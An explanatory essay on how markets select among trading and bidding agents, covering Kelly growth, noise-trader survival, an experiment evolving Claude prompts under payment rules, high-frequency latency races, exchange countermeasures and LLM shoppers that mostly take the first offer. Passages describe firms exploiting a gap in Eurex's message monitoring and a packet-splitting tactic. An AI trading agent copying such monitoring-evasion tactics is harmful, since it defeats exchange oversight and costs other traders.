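When returns vary, it is less obvious which agent counts as better. In the standard example from *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), an agent stakes all its money each round and has an equal chance of gaining 50 per cent or losing 40 per cent. The average return is (50 − 40) / 2, or 5 per cent a round. But a gain followed by a loss turns $100 into $150 and then $90, and the reverse order also ends at $90. An agent with equal numbers of gains and losses therefore loses about 5 per cent of its money a round.

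After 20 rounds, the average balance across a very large group of these agents would be about $265, while the typical agent would have about $35. Only about a quarter would have more than they started with, and a few long winning streaks account for the high average.

An agent that stakes only a quarter of its money on the same gamble gains 12.5 per cent or loses 10 per cent. Its average return is lower, at 1.25 per cent a round, but a gain and a loss together now multiply its money by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. If both agents reinvest for long enough, the cautious one will almost certainly hold nearly all the money, because its returns have the higher geometric mean, the steady rate that would produce the same final balance. The Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper on betting, is to choose the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, which for this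 gamble is exactly one quarter.

The same calculation applies to trading with borrowed money. If a trader puts a fraction θ of its wealth into shares and the rest into a safe asset, a standard model gives its long-run growth rate as

r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ²

where r is the safe return, μ the average return on shares and σ their volatility, a measure of how much their returns vary. Let r be 2 per cent, μ 6 per cent and σ 20 per cent. A trader with all its wealth in shares (θ = 1) grows at 4 per cent a year. If it borrows to double its position, its average return rises to 10 per cent but its growth falls to 2 per cent, no better than the safe asset. At three times its wealth it shrinks by 4 per cent a year. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) derives this formula while attacking a school of thought that tells people to maximise growth. Whether a person ought to do so is a separate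 question from whose wealth will grow fastest.

Long-run growth is the right measure of fitness only over a long horizon. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) points out that over a single step, the strategy with the highest average return may be better. *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024) notes, from simulations of selection among gamblers, that the geometric mean also becomes less relevant when an agent takes many gambles at once. An autobidder that spends a cent on each of a million impressions spreads its risk so widely that its average profit and its growth are almost the same. The two can differ more for a trader with a few large positions.

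Short contests reward boldness even more. If 20 of the bold agents and 20 of the cautious ones each bet independently for two rounds, the chance that at least one bold agent wins twice is over 99 per cent. A bold agent that wins twice is up 125 per cent, while a cautious one can gain at most 27 per cent. An owner who copies the leader after two rounds will therefore almost always copy an agent that loses money in the long run.

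### The economists' market selection argument

Economists made a selection argument about firms and investors long before anyone applied one to software. Economic theory assumes that firms maximise profit, but few managers do the calculations it describes. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that they don't need to. Firms that make losses disappear, so the survivors are the profitable ones, however their managers made decisions. In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an observer might wrongly conclude that their drivers had planned ahead.

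Alchian made the fairly modest claim that a firm has to make a profit, which requires it to be better than its actual competitors. The best possible firm may never have existed. Alchian also gave luck a large role, which he illustrated with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with the same player ahead the entire time. A long record of success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many players started. In Alchian's theory, imitation of successful firms plays the role that heredity plays in biological evolution.

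In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximise profit (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). In his view, firms that behave as if they were maximising prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. Friedman and later economists applied the same reasoning to investors. In this account, traders with mistaken beliefs buy too high and sell too low, lose their money to better-informed traders, and eventually stop affecting prices.

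Economists have proved a version of this for some markets. Suppose two traders repeatedly bet on whether a price will rise or fall, and each splits all its money between the two outcomes in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. The true chance of a rise is 50 per cent. The first trader believes this, but the second believes the chance is 60 per cent. Each rise multiplies the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's by 0.6 / 0.5, and each fall multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.5, so a rise and a fall together multiply it by 0.96. If the traders start with equal wealth, then after 50 rises and 50 falls the second has 11.5 per cent of their combined money.

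In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible future event. They prove that if traders are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs survive and the others vanish, regardless of how willing each is to take risks.

### Where the argument fails

The result can fail in real markets, which are not complete. Blume and Easley describe a case where some traders are too optimistic about a share and drive up its price. Rational traders respond by saving less and spending more now, so the optimists eventually displace them. Software agents do not spend money on themselves, but their owners can take profits out. An excellent agent whose owner withdraws its earnings every month may end up with less capital than a mediocre one whose owner leaves them in.

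The argument also has problems when applied to firms. Dutta and Radner, whose work the 2007 survey summarises, show that a firm that maximises expected payments to its owners keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses can eventually bankrupt it. Different rules give a firm the best chance of long-run survival. Another problem is that prices depend on which firms are present. As one kind of firm grows, it changes prices and may make another kind more profitable, and efficient firms can lose out to inefficient ones in the process.

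The best-known challenge concerns noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) shows that such traders can earn higher average returns than rational ones. Their moods are unpredictable, so betting against them is risky and rational traders hold back. But a higher average return does not guarantee survival, as the example of the coin-tossing agent shows.

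De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, therefore examined whether noise traders survive. Their noise traders misjudge how much returns vary. In the share example above, a cautious investor with accurate beliefs might put half its wealth into shares and grow at 3.5 per cent a year. A trader who underestimates the risk might put in everything and grow at 4 per cent, because its mistake moves it closer to the fastest-growing portfolio. De Long and colleagues find that some noise traders will almost certainly come to hold a large part of all wealth.

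The weak point of their model is its assumption that noise traders do not affect prices. If overconfident traders held most of the money, prices would reflect their mistakes and others could profit from them. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) lets prices respond. Irrational traders never survive in its model if the rational traders hold the fastest-growing portfolio, but they survive under some conditions if the rational traders are more cautious. The paper also shows that traders can affect prices without surviving in any meaningful sense. In its simplest example, a trader with almost no wealth spends most of it on claims that pay out when a share's dividend is low. Other traders are reluctant to give up income in those situations, so the small purchase roughly halves the share's price relative to a safe bond. A rare agent with little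 money can therefore still change the prices that everyone else in the market faces.

In recent models, which traders survive depends on the setting. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025), the traders most likely to survive are conformists, who take other traders' beliefs into account when they interpret news. They do worse when the truth is certain and extreme, because the crowd's moderate view keeps their own beliefs too moderate. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models how the proportions of different types of trader change over time. Whether less rational traders persist depends on how the types affect each other's profits and on the difference in their costs. Because of that cost difference, a simple trading agent that is cheap to run could survive alongside a better one that is expensive to run.

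### An experiment with twenty language-model agents

Unlike these models, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses a real AI system, in a small market designed to meet Lewontin's conditions. In each run, 20 agents spent 25 rounds on arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

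Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

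The agents had no information about the payment rules or the possibility of bankruptcy. They had no memory and received no feedback, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. Any improvement had to come from which prompts remained and which the experimenters copied.

A third, neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They needed this condition to distinguish the effects of selection from the effects of the model's rewriting. If the model tends to make prompts longer and more careful whenever it rewrites them, accuracy could rise without selection.

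The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Of 20 founding agents, number with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The payment rules explain why the populations changed so fast. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even at 80 per cent correct, and a new agent that gets its first three answers wrong goes bankrupt. In the token market, an agent that writes 309 tokens a round loses 209 and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. One that writes 160 still loses money but lasts until the seventeenth. The average agent in the last round was therefore still losing money, but more slowly than the agents it replaced. In eight of the ten token-market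 runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewriting may have had some bias towards careful prompts. Selection therefore cannot be credited with the whole rise from 37 to 94 per cent in the accuracy market. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, though token use was not significantly higher. The token market gives stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy and token use both fell even though any bias in the rewriting seemed to push them up.

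### Correlated traits

The token-market agents' accuracy collapsed, even though they were not rewarded for wrong answers, because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. The model does better at long arithmetic when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection had not created it.

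In the standard model from genetics, the expected change in an unpriced trait is the strength of selection on the priced trait multiplied by the inherited covariance between the two traits, which measures how much they vary together. The token market selected against token use, which covaried positively with accuracy, so accuracy fell. Successful prompts in that market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations".

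A trading firm that kept only its fastest programs might lose forecasting accuracy in the same way, if those programs were fast because they calculated less. The firm would probably notice, because bad forecasts would lose it money. A side effect that lost the firm no money could become much more severe. If the most profitable programs also made prices less stable for everyone else, the firm's accounts would not record that harm. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that their agents, which were inaccurate but needed little computation, resemble the selfish AI that some writers fear, although no agent in the experiment pursued an interest of its own.

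The experiment shows that language-model agents can evolve under market rules, but not how often they do. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, as many real customers in effect do. They describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that programmers use deliberately, with money as the score. To isolate selection, they did not let the agents trade, set prices or communicate with one another, so collusion could not have arisen in their market.

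## How securities trading rewards speed and aggressiveness

Securities exchanges time-stamp every message they receive, and regulators have let some economists see which firm sent each one. Researchers can therefore measure how much firms earn from speed and aggressiveness and, less directly, whether fast and aggressive firms become more common.

### Why the first to react gets paid

Latency arbitrage is profiting by reacting first to news that everyone can see. Aquilina and colleagues describe these opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that speed mostly decides who gets them. One example is the stale offer at $20.02 after the index future jumped in Chicago. Others arise because the same US share can trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can leave stale quotes on the rest.

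In older theories of trading, a trader profits by knowing something that others don't. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why traders on modern exchanges can also profit from public news. An exchange accepts messages at any instant and processes them one at a time, so even when several firms are equally fast, one comes first and gets all the profit.

In the earlier example the prize was $16. Suppose firm B made the stale offer, four other firms want to buy it, and all five are equally fast. Each buyer has a one-in-five chance of being first, so it expects to gain $3.20 from each jump. Firm B cancels in time on one jump in five and loses $16 on each of the other four, an average loss of $12.80 per jump. It will keep quoting only if that pays as well as sniping, so between jumps it needs to earn $16 from the spread, enough to cover its $12.80 average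 loss and match the $3.20 a sniper expects to gain. Ordinary investors pay that $16 through a wider spread.

In this model, quoting and sniping are equally profitable, so the market rewards speed without favouring aggressive firms over passive ones. A slow firm can also survive by quoting. It loses the full $16 to snipers, who hit its quotes at every jump, but it earns $16 from the same spread and breaks even.

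### Why only relative speed counts

Suppose one of the four snipers rents a faster connection for the equivalent of $2 a jump. It is first every time, and its expected gain rises from $3.20 to $14 after paying the rent. The other firms win nothing until they rent the same connection. Once all five have it, each again has a one-in-five chance of being first and earns $1.20 a jump after rent. Together they spend $10 a jump and none is faster than the others, but a firm that gave up the connection would lose every race.

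The next improvement in equipment restarts the process. In 2021 Aquilina and colleagues wrote that firms had measured the race in thousandths of a second a decade earlier, and now measured it in millionths and even billionths. Firms had built microwave links between cities, moved their algorithms from software into hardware, and rented space beside exchanges and on their roofs. The speed of light limits how fast a signal can travel, but a firm that gets closer to that limit than its rivals still wins.

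Profits need not fall as all firms get faster. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, studied the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index, from August 2010 to August 2012. They measured how quickly a firm could trade aggressively after having an order filled. In October 2010 the fastest tenth of their observations averaged about 1.5 milliseconds. By August 2012 these firms were doing so within one millisecond. Average profits varied from month to month with no clear trend.

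### What the London Stock Exchange's messages showed

An ordinary record of the order book omits failed attempts, so it shows who won a stale quote but not who else tried. Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which includes the notices sent to firms that were too late. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, obtained about 2.2 billion messages from the exchange, covering the 350 largest UK shares over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015.

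Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the same quote at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange.

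Races accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. This figure depends on how close together two messages must be to count as a race, and it rose to 44 per cent when Aquilina and colleagues allowed a gap of up to three milliseconds.

The average race was worth only about £2, and nine in ten were worth no more than about £7. In roughly a fifth of races, the winner's trade showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and made 87 per cent of the failed attempts, so even the leading firms lost often, mostly to one another.

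At 537 races a day and £2 a race, the stakes are £1,074 a day for one stock, or about £27 million a year for 100 stocks over 250 trading days. The paper's total for the UK, based on the ratio of race profits to trading volume, is about £60 million a year. That figure covers the whole UK market, so smaller companies and trading on other exchanges probably explain much of the difference. If six firms took 82 per cent of the £60 million, they would average around £8 million each before paying for their equipment.

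Extending the same ratio to share trading worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The global figure is much less certain than the UK one because it assumes that other countries' markets work like London's. It also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds. Budish and colleagues had earlier estimated that one type of trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

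The top six firms in the London races also traded mostly aggressively. They did 80 per cent of the liquidity taking in races but supplied only 42 per cent of the quotes that the winners took. On balance, money therefore flowed from slower firms to the fastest ones, and four of the six did most of this sniping of slower firms' standing orders.

### Whether aggressive firms earn more

Researchers call a trading firm aggressive if it mostly takes liquidity, regardless of whether it fully exploits its private information or places orders it intends to cancel (spoofing).

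Baron and colleagues could see who was on each side of every E-mini trade. They identified 85 high-frequency firms, which traded very large volumes and held few contracts overnight. They classed a firm as aggressive if it took liquidity in more than 60 per cent of its volume and as passive if it did so in less than 20 per cent. Most firms kept to one style for the full two years.

| | Aggressive | Mixed | Passive |
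|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 18 | 39 | 28 |
| Average alpha, per year | 90.67% | 28.18% | 23.22% |
| Average trading revenue per firm, per day | $74,000 | $27,910 | $12,600 |
| Sharpe ratio | 4.29 | 5.26 | 5.85 |

Alpha is the return left after subtracting what market movements and a few other common risks would explain. A few very successful firms raise the aggressive group's average. The group's median alpha was 37.06 per cent, so the typical aggressive firm beat the average passive one, but by much less than the gap between the averages. The returns are also calculated as if firms put up the full value of their contracts. In practice they need to deposit only about a tenth, so actual returns on capital were probably several times higher in all three groups.

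The order reverses in the last row of the table, where passive firms had the highest Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility). A company that gave more money each month to whichever of its trading desks had the highest return would tend to expand its aggressive desks, but it would tend to expand the passive ones if it ranked them by Sharpe ratio.

The aggressive firms were evidently good at forecasting as well as fast, since sniping stale quotes within microseconds does not explain most of their profits. Baron and colleagues broke down each firm's profits by how long they took to earn. As a group, aggressive firms lost money over periods of up to 1,000 market transactions, probably because they paid the spread on each trade. They made money over periods of 1,000 to 100,000 transactions, or between a minute and a half and nearly three hours at around ten transactions a second.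 Passive firms earned the spread quickly and then lost some of it as prices moved against them.

Aggressive firms also depended on other traders' willingness to quote. About 45 per cent of what they earned in the minute after a trade came from mixed and passive high-frequency firms. If passive firms left the market, aggressive ones would have fewer quotes to trade against, and their profits would probably fall. The advantage of being aggressive therefore depends partly on how many firms are already aggressive, which could stop aggressive trading from taking over completely.

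### Speed in Swedish shares

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, tested the role of speed more directly with Swedish data. The 2017 working paper of the same title describes the 16 high-frequency firms they followed in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. A firm's rank in speed explained its revenue better than its reaction time in milliseconds did. The five fastest firms earned more than the rest, and the fastest earned the most.

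The fastest firms made more money because they reached more opportunities. They did not earn more per krona traded, and their individual trades were no more accurate than those of slower firms. In this market, a faster firm could make more money than its competitors with a forecasting model no better than theirs.

Fast firms might earn more only because they are well run, so the Swedish study examined what happened when firms' speed rankings changed. The Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections in March 2011 and again in September 2012, and firms that moved up the ranking earned more afterwards. This is the best evidence that speed itself raises revenue, although it was not a true experiment because firms chose whether to buy the faster connections.

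Speed also helped when firms traded passively. The fastest firms kept more of the spread on their own quotes, and after a jump in the index future they were less likely to sell at too low a price. A market can thus favour fast agents without favouring aggressive ones, since market makers need speed to cancel outdated quotes before snipers can buy at them.

Only about half of the 16 firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds in the market. The others may have used their computers for slower calculations, such as combining news with information about other traders' orders. They earned less on average, but some stayed in business.

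### Selection on a trait, or on skill and capital

Selection requires past success to predict future success, and it does so much better in E-mini trading than in most investing. Baron and colleagues regressed each firm's monthly return on its return in the previous month and found a coefficient of 0.72 for aggressive firms and 0.73 for passive ones. A firm that beat its group's average by ten percentage points in one month would typically beat it by about seven in the next. Mutual funds show little such persistence.

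The records of firms entering and leaving the market are harder to interpret. Established aggressive firms in the E-mini earned about 0.67 per cent a day, but aggressive newcomers lost about 0.08 per cent a day in their first month. Their daily chance of leaving that month was also 1.86 percentage points higher than an established firm's, which alone would remove about a third of them over 21 trading days. Passive newcomers did about as well as established passive firms and were not significantly more likely to leave.

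Aggressive trading therefore paid best among established firms and worst among newcomers, so the high average alpha is a poor guide to what an owner could expect from starting a new aggressive agent. Aggressive firms also exited faster than passive ones, although those that remained may have been better at what they did. This looks like selection for skill, experience or equipment within the aggressive group, and is much weaker evidence that the market selects for aggressiveness itself.

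Aggressive firms' share of E-mini volume rose from 15 per cent in August 2010 to 23 per cent in August 2012, mostly because other firms traded less. The whole market shrank by about 27 per cent over that period, from roughly 3.2 million contracts a day to 2.3 million, while the aggressive firms' own trading grew only from about 485,000 contracts a day to 526,000. The rise in their share therefore overstates how much aggressive trading spread.

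"Exit" in these data means that a firm stopped trading one contract. Its owner may have closed the business, moved the same program to another market or given up after a bad month. The data also don't record how often surviving firms replaced their programs.

The case for selection on speed is stronger, because faster connections raised revenue and the slower Swedish entrants were more likely to leave. But a fast agent is hard to copy. Even if its code runs equally well on any server, the copy will lose races if its server is farther from the exchange or uses a slower link. Speed therefore spreads only among owners who can pay for it, which in practice favours rich firms. However, Baron and colleagues found no sign in the accounts of five large trading firms that higher revenue went with higher technology or operating costs.

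### Fast traders and the cost of trading

High-frequency trading can cost slower traders money and still leave them better off than they were under human trading. The cost of trading shares fell sharply during the change from human to electronic trading. Most of that fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms were replacing people with computers, rather than during the later competition over microseconds.

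Baron and colleagues reviewed evidence from that later period, in studies of occasions when exchanges upgraded their technology or changed their fees, which gave fast traders a reason to trade more or less. These studies generally found that more high-frequency trading narrowed spreads and reduced costs for both institutions and small investors. A market maker that can quickly cancel a stale quote loses less to snipers, so it can afford to quote a narrower spread.

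The remaining cost is small for any one investor. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage adds about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) to the cost of trades outside races, or 53 pence on a purchase of £10,000. But the average spread that investors paid was only a little over three basis points, so removing latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. Baron and colleagues estimate that high-frequency firms in the E-mini cost everyone else 0.22 basis points, or $1.10 on a contract worth about $50,000.

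The two sets of findings are compatible because the older studies compare markets with more and less fast trading, while Aquilina and colleagues compare today's market with one where trading is still computerized but firms no longer profit from winning races. Market makers need speed to cancel quotes and snipers need it to buy, but only the snipers make quoting more expensive for others.

### From microseconds to nanoseconds

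The London messages are now more than ten years old, but Deutsche Börse has published newer measurements from Eurex, the large futures exchange it runs in Frankfurt. Its *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that a reaction to a market event in February 2025 took at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) because of the exchange's own equipment. In the most active products, about ten participants reacted within 43 nanoseconds of that minimum, about the time a signal takes to travel nine metres of cable. The exchange keeps the cables to its customers' servers equal in length to within 35 centimetres so that no customer has an advantage.

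The London and Frankfurt figures are not directly comparable, because the London figure measures the gap between a winner and a loser, while the Frankfurt figure measures how close the fastest firms are to a technical limit. But if ten firms are within 43 nanoseconds of one another, no firm can still beat all of them by 5 microseconds.

Trading firms that can hardly react any faster have tried to start sending orders earlier. A message from the exchange arrives as a stream of bits, with the price and quantity up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bit. A machine using speculative triggering begins to send its order when the first bits arrive, before the price does. Starting early reserves a place in the queue at the exchange's network switch. If the rest of the message doesn't warrant a trade, the machine abandons the order partway through sending it.

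These false starts burdened the exchange's computers, so in 2020 Eurex created an address to which firms could redirect an unwanted order partway through sending it. The first switch then deletes the order before it reaches the trading system. Deutsche Börse reports that the number of messages reaching the system fell significantly. Eurex later added an early signal in its data to show whether a trade involved only one contract. Traders again adapted quickly, and speculative reactions to these tiny trades also fell significantly.

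Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports an allegation by Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, that some of its rivals sent Eurex a continuous stream of malformed data that the exchange's counters could not detect. According to Mosaic, when news arrived, these rivals could turn the data they were already sending into an order that seemed to have started a few nanoseconds before the news. The consultancy Celent compares this to keeping a hand on the buzzer in a game show.

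Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds and a fourfold increase in the chance of being first. A Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding* puts the gain at about 3.2 nanoseconds. Mosaic claimed that other firms had lost €75 million, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, and later raised the figure to as much as €100 million. All these numbers come from Mosaic, a competitor that says the practice nearly bankrupted it. Eurex denies the allegations, and a German court rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the allegations were true.

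If Mosaic is even roughly right, a few nanoseconds can decide which firm gets most of the profit, and the advantage came from a networking trick that exploited a gap in the exchange's monitoring. An agent without the trick would have lost even if its forecasts were better.

### Rules that change what the market rewards

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges remove the reward for being first by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive in each interval and match them at a single price.

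Suppose the share price jumps to $20.10 midway through an interval while firm B is still offering 200 shares at $20.02. Firm B has about 50 milliseconds to cancel, which is plenty of time even for a fairly slow agent. If firm B doesn't cancel, the firms that want its shares all get their orders in before the auction, so they have to compete on price. A firm that bids $20.05 loses to one that bids $20.08, and competition pushes the price close to $20.10, so firm B loses little or nothing.

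Speed would still matter for news that breaks just before an auction. A sniper 100 microseconds faster than firm B could exploit its lead only if the jump fell within a particular 100-microsecond window, a thousandth of a 100-millisecond interval. Even then, two equally fast snipers would have to outbid each other. The auction would favour agents that estimate the share's value accurately over those that react a few nanoseconds sooner.

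The proposal has had little success with exchanges. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Batch auctions would delay investors' trades slightly, though few people would notice a tenth of a second. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that the firms that profit from the speed race have a strong incentive to keep the present system.

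More exchanges have tried speed bumps, which are deliberate delays. A delay that applies equally to every message does not change who arrives first, but it can still protect some investors if the exchange updates the prices of their orders during the delay. Other speed bumps delay only orders that take liquidity. Firm B's cancellation then goes through at once while the snipers' orders wait, so firm B can be slower than its rivals as long as it reacts within the delay. Critics say that market makers can then display attractive offers and withdraw them when somebody tries to accept.

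Toronto's Alpha exchange introduced a delay of this second type, lasting one to three milliseconds, in 2015. Economists who studied it disagree about whether it raised trading costs across the Canadian market. Eurex similarly protects standing orders in options. According to the trade newsletter *Venue-Specific Latency*, this protection greatly changed the value of speed in options trading, while conditions for futures strategies stayed fairly stable. A firm that trades both may therefore keep its fastest agents for futures and use different ones for options.

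Exchanges can also act against a particular tactic. Some traders at CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, sent the first part of an order before a market event and completed it afterwards. Bawa (2026), in *Inside the TCP Packet Splitting Exploit*, reports that a three-microsecond penalty ended this practice. The penalty was longer than the time the tactic saved.

Eurex announced in December 2025 that, from 20 April 2026, it would count every data packet a firm sends, including malformed ones, toward its unchanged limit of 30,000 a second on each connection. Global Trading's sources called this an effective ban on the practice Mosaic had described, while Eurex said it was only clarifying how it enforced existing limits. Global Trading also reported that exchanges in New York and Hong Kong, as well as the American exchange Cboe, took a stricter approach early in 2026.

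The Securities and Exchange Commission suspended Cboe's rule in March 2026 and began proceedings to decide whether to approve it, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change*. Katten's *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe’s New Disruptive Trading Rule* explains that Cboe had used a quick procedure meant for uncontroversial rules, even though this one placed many new obligations on traders without public comment. An exchange may need months to get a rule against a new tactic approved, but a trading firm can use the tactic as soon as its engineers have built it. Meanwhile, the tactic keeps earning money, and rivals have a reason to copy it.

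### What is left for large, slow models

Language models are too slow to win these races, since a two-second reply takes 200,000 times as long as the 10 microseconds that often separated winners from losers in London. But they can still lose money when faster firms race to trade against their outdated orders. If a customer's language model leaves an order to sell at $20.02 and the share jumps to $20.10, faster firms will buy at the old price before the model has processed the news. In London, participants outside the top six supplied 58 per cent of the quotes that winners took in races. A slow agent can reduce the risk by trading immediately at the current price, which costs it the spread, or by handing its orders to an execution algorithm that can cancel them quickly.

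Slow models can compete more easily over longer periods. The aggressive E-mini firms made their profits over minutes and hours, long enough for a large model to read a document and revise a forecast. But those firms traded quickly once they had a forecast, so a slow model would probably need a faster program to place its orders.

Slower trading can also become a race. Suppose two language models read the same earnings report and both conclude that a share is underpriced. One responds in two seconds and buys at the low price. The other takes five seconds, and by then the price has risen. If this happens often, owners have an incentive to choose models that reason less before trading. The pressure is weaker when the news is hard to interpret and the models reach different conclusions, because trading first on a wrong conclusion loses money.

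## How ad auctions reward speed and high bids

An ad exchange waits for a deadline and then compares the sealed bids, so a bid that arrives after 20 milliseconds has no advantage over an equal bid that arrives after 90. Once an agent is fast enough to meet the deadline, the size of its bid matters more than its speed. On a securities exchange, by contrast, an agent whose order arrives a microsecond before its rivals' orders can take the whole profit.

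### Deadlines in ad auctions

Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for outside bidders, depending on the ad format and type of auction. Each request includes the exact limit, and Google excludes any response that arrives later. The limit includes network travel time, so if it is 100 milliseconds and the round trip takes 40, the agent has 60 left to choose a bid.

An agent that is often late can lose chances to bid in later auctions as well as the ones it misses. Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering* requires 85 per cent of responses to arrive in time, and Google throttles bidders that can't consistently manage this. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* sets a stricter standard for bidders that want impressions from a particular trading location, allowing at most 2 per cent of requests to exceed the deadline. A bidder that wants impressions from both coasts of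 the United States usually needs servers on both. Deadlines also vary between companies. PPC Land notes that Microsoft's Xandr exchange sets its own time limit for each member and data centre, and that publishers using header bidding set a separate limit.

These rules remove slow agents but do not favour the fastest of the rest. Speed still helps indirectly, because an agent that spends less time on the network has more time to calculate. In 2014, Google promised bidders hosted in its own cloud a full 100 milliseconds to process each request. A bidder with that much time can run a larger model and may estimate an impression's value more accurately. But an extra millisecond of calculation probably changes few bids.

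IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, wants to remove most of the travel time. Its Agentic RTB Framework, released for comment in November 2025, lets companies put bidding models and fraud checks in containers, which are packages of software that can run in the same data centre as the exchange. According to Digiday, such agents currently have to communicate over the open internet, which makes it nearly impossible to work together in real time. MarTech's *IAB Tech Lab unveils Agentic RTB Framework* reports a promised 80 per cent cut in latency. If that applied to the 40 milliseconds of travel in the example above, the agent would have 92 milliseconds to calculate instead of 60.

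Containers may also give agents better information. The property website Zillow was the first brand advertiser to test bidding from a container, according to PPC Land, and the test gave it details about web pages that ordinary bid requests leave out.

### When bidding last was an advantage

Sealed bids protect bidders only if nobody can see them before bidding. Google's exchange, AdX, once had a "last look", which let it bid after seeing the best offer from rival exchanges. Suppose the travel agency bids $7 through a rival exchange and the shoe shop, which values the impression at $10, bids through AdX. With sealed first-price bids, the shop has to guess the agency's bid, and might bid $8 to be safe. With a last look, AdX can win the impression for the shop at $7.01. The agency can win only by bidding more than anyone on AdX will pay, because AdX can beat any lower bid by a cent.

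The advantage came from information, not fast equipment. An owner who compared identical bidding programs on AdX and a rival exchange would have seen better results on AdX and might have credited the software. A proposed judgment on the US Department of Justice's website (2025) forbids Google to "reimplement" the practice, so Google had apparently ended it before the court ruled on its ad business.

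### When a language model is the buyer

A language model that shops for a customer may receive offers one at a time and can accept one before the others arrive. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market of this kind. Language models acting for customers searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, put questions to agents acting for the businesses, and paid for one of the offers they received.

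The buyers overwhelmingly took the first offer. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a post about the same experiments, gives the share of purchases by the order in which offers arrived.

| Buyer's model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
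| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

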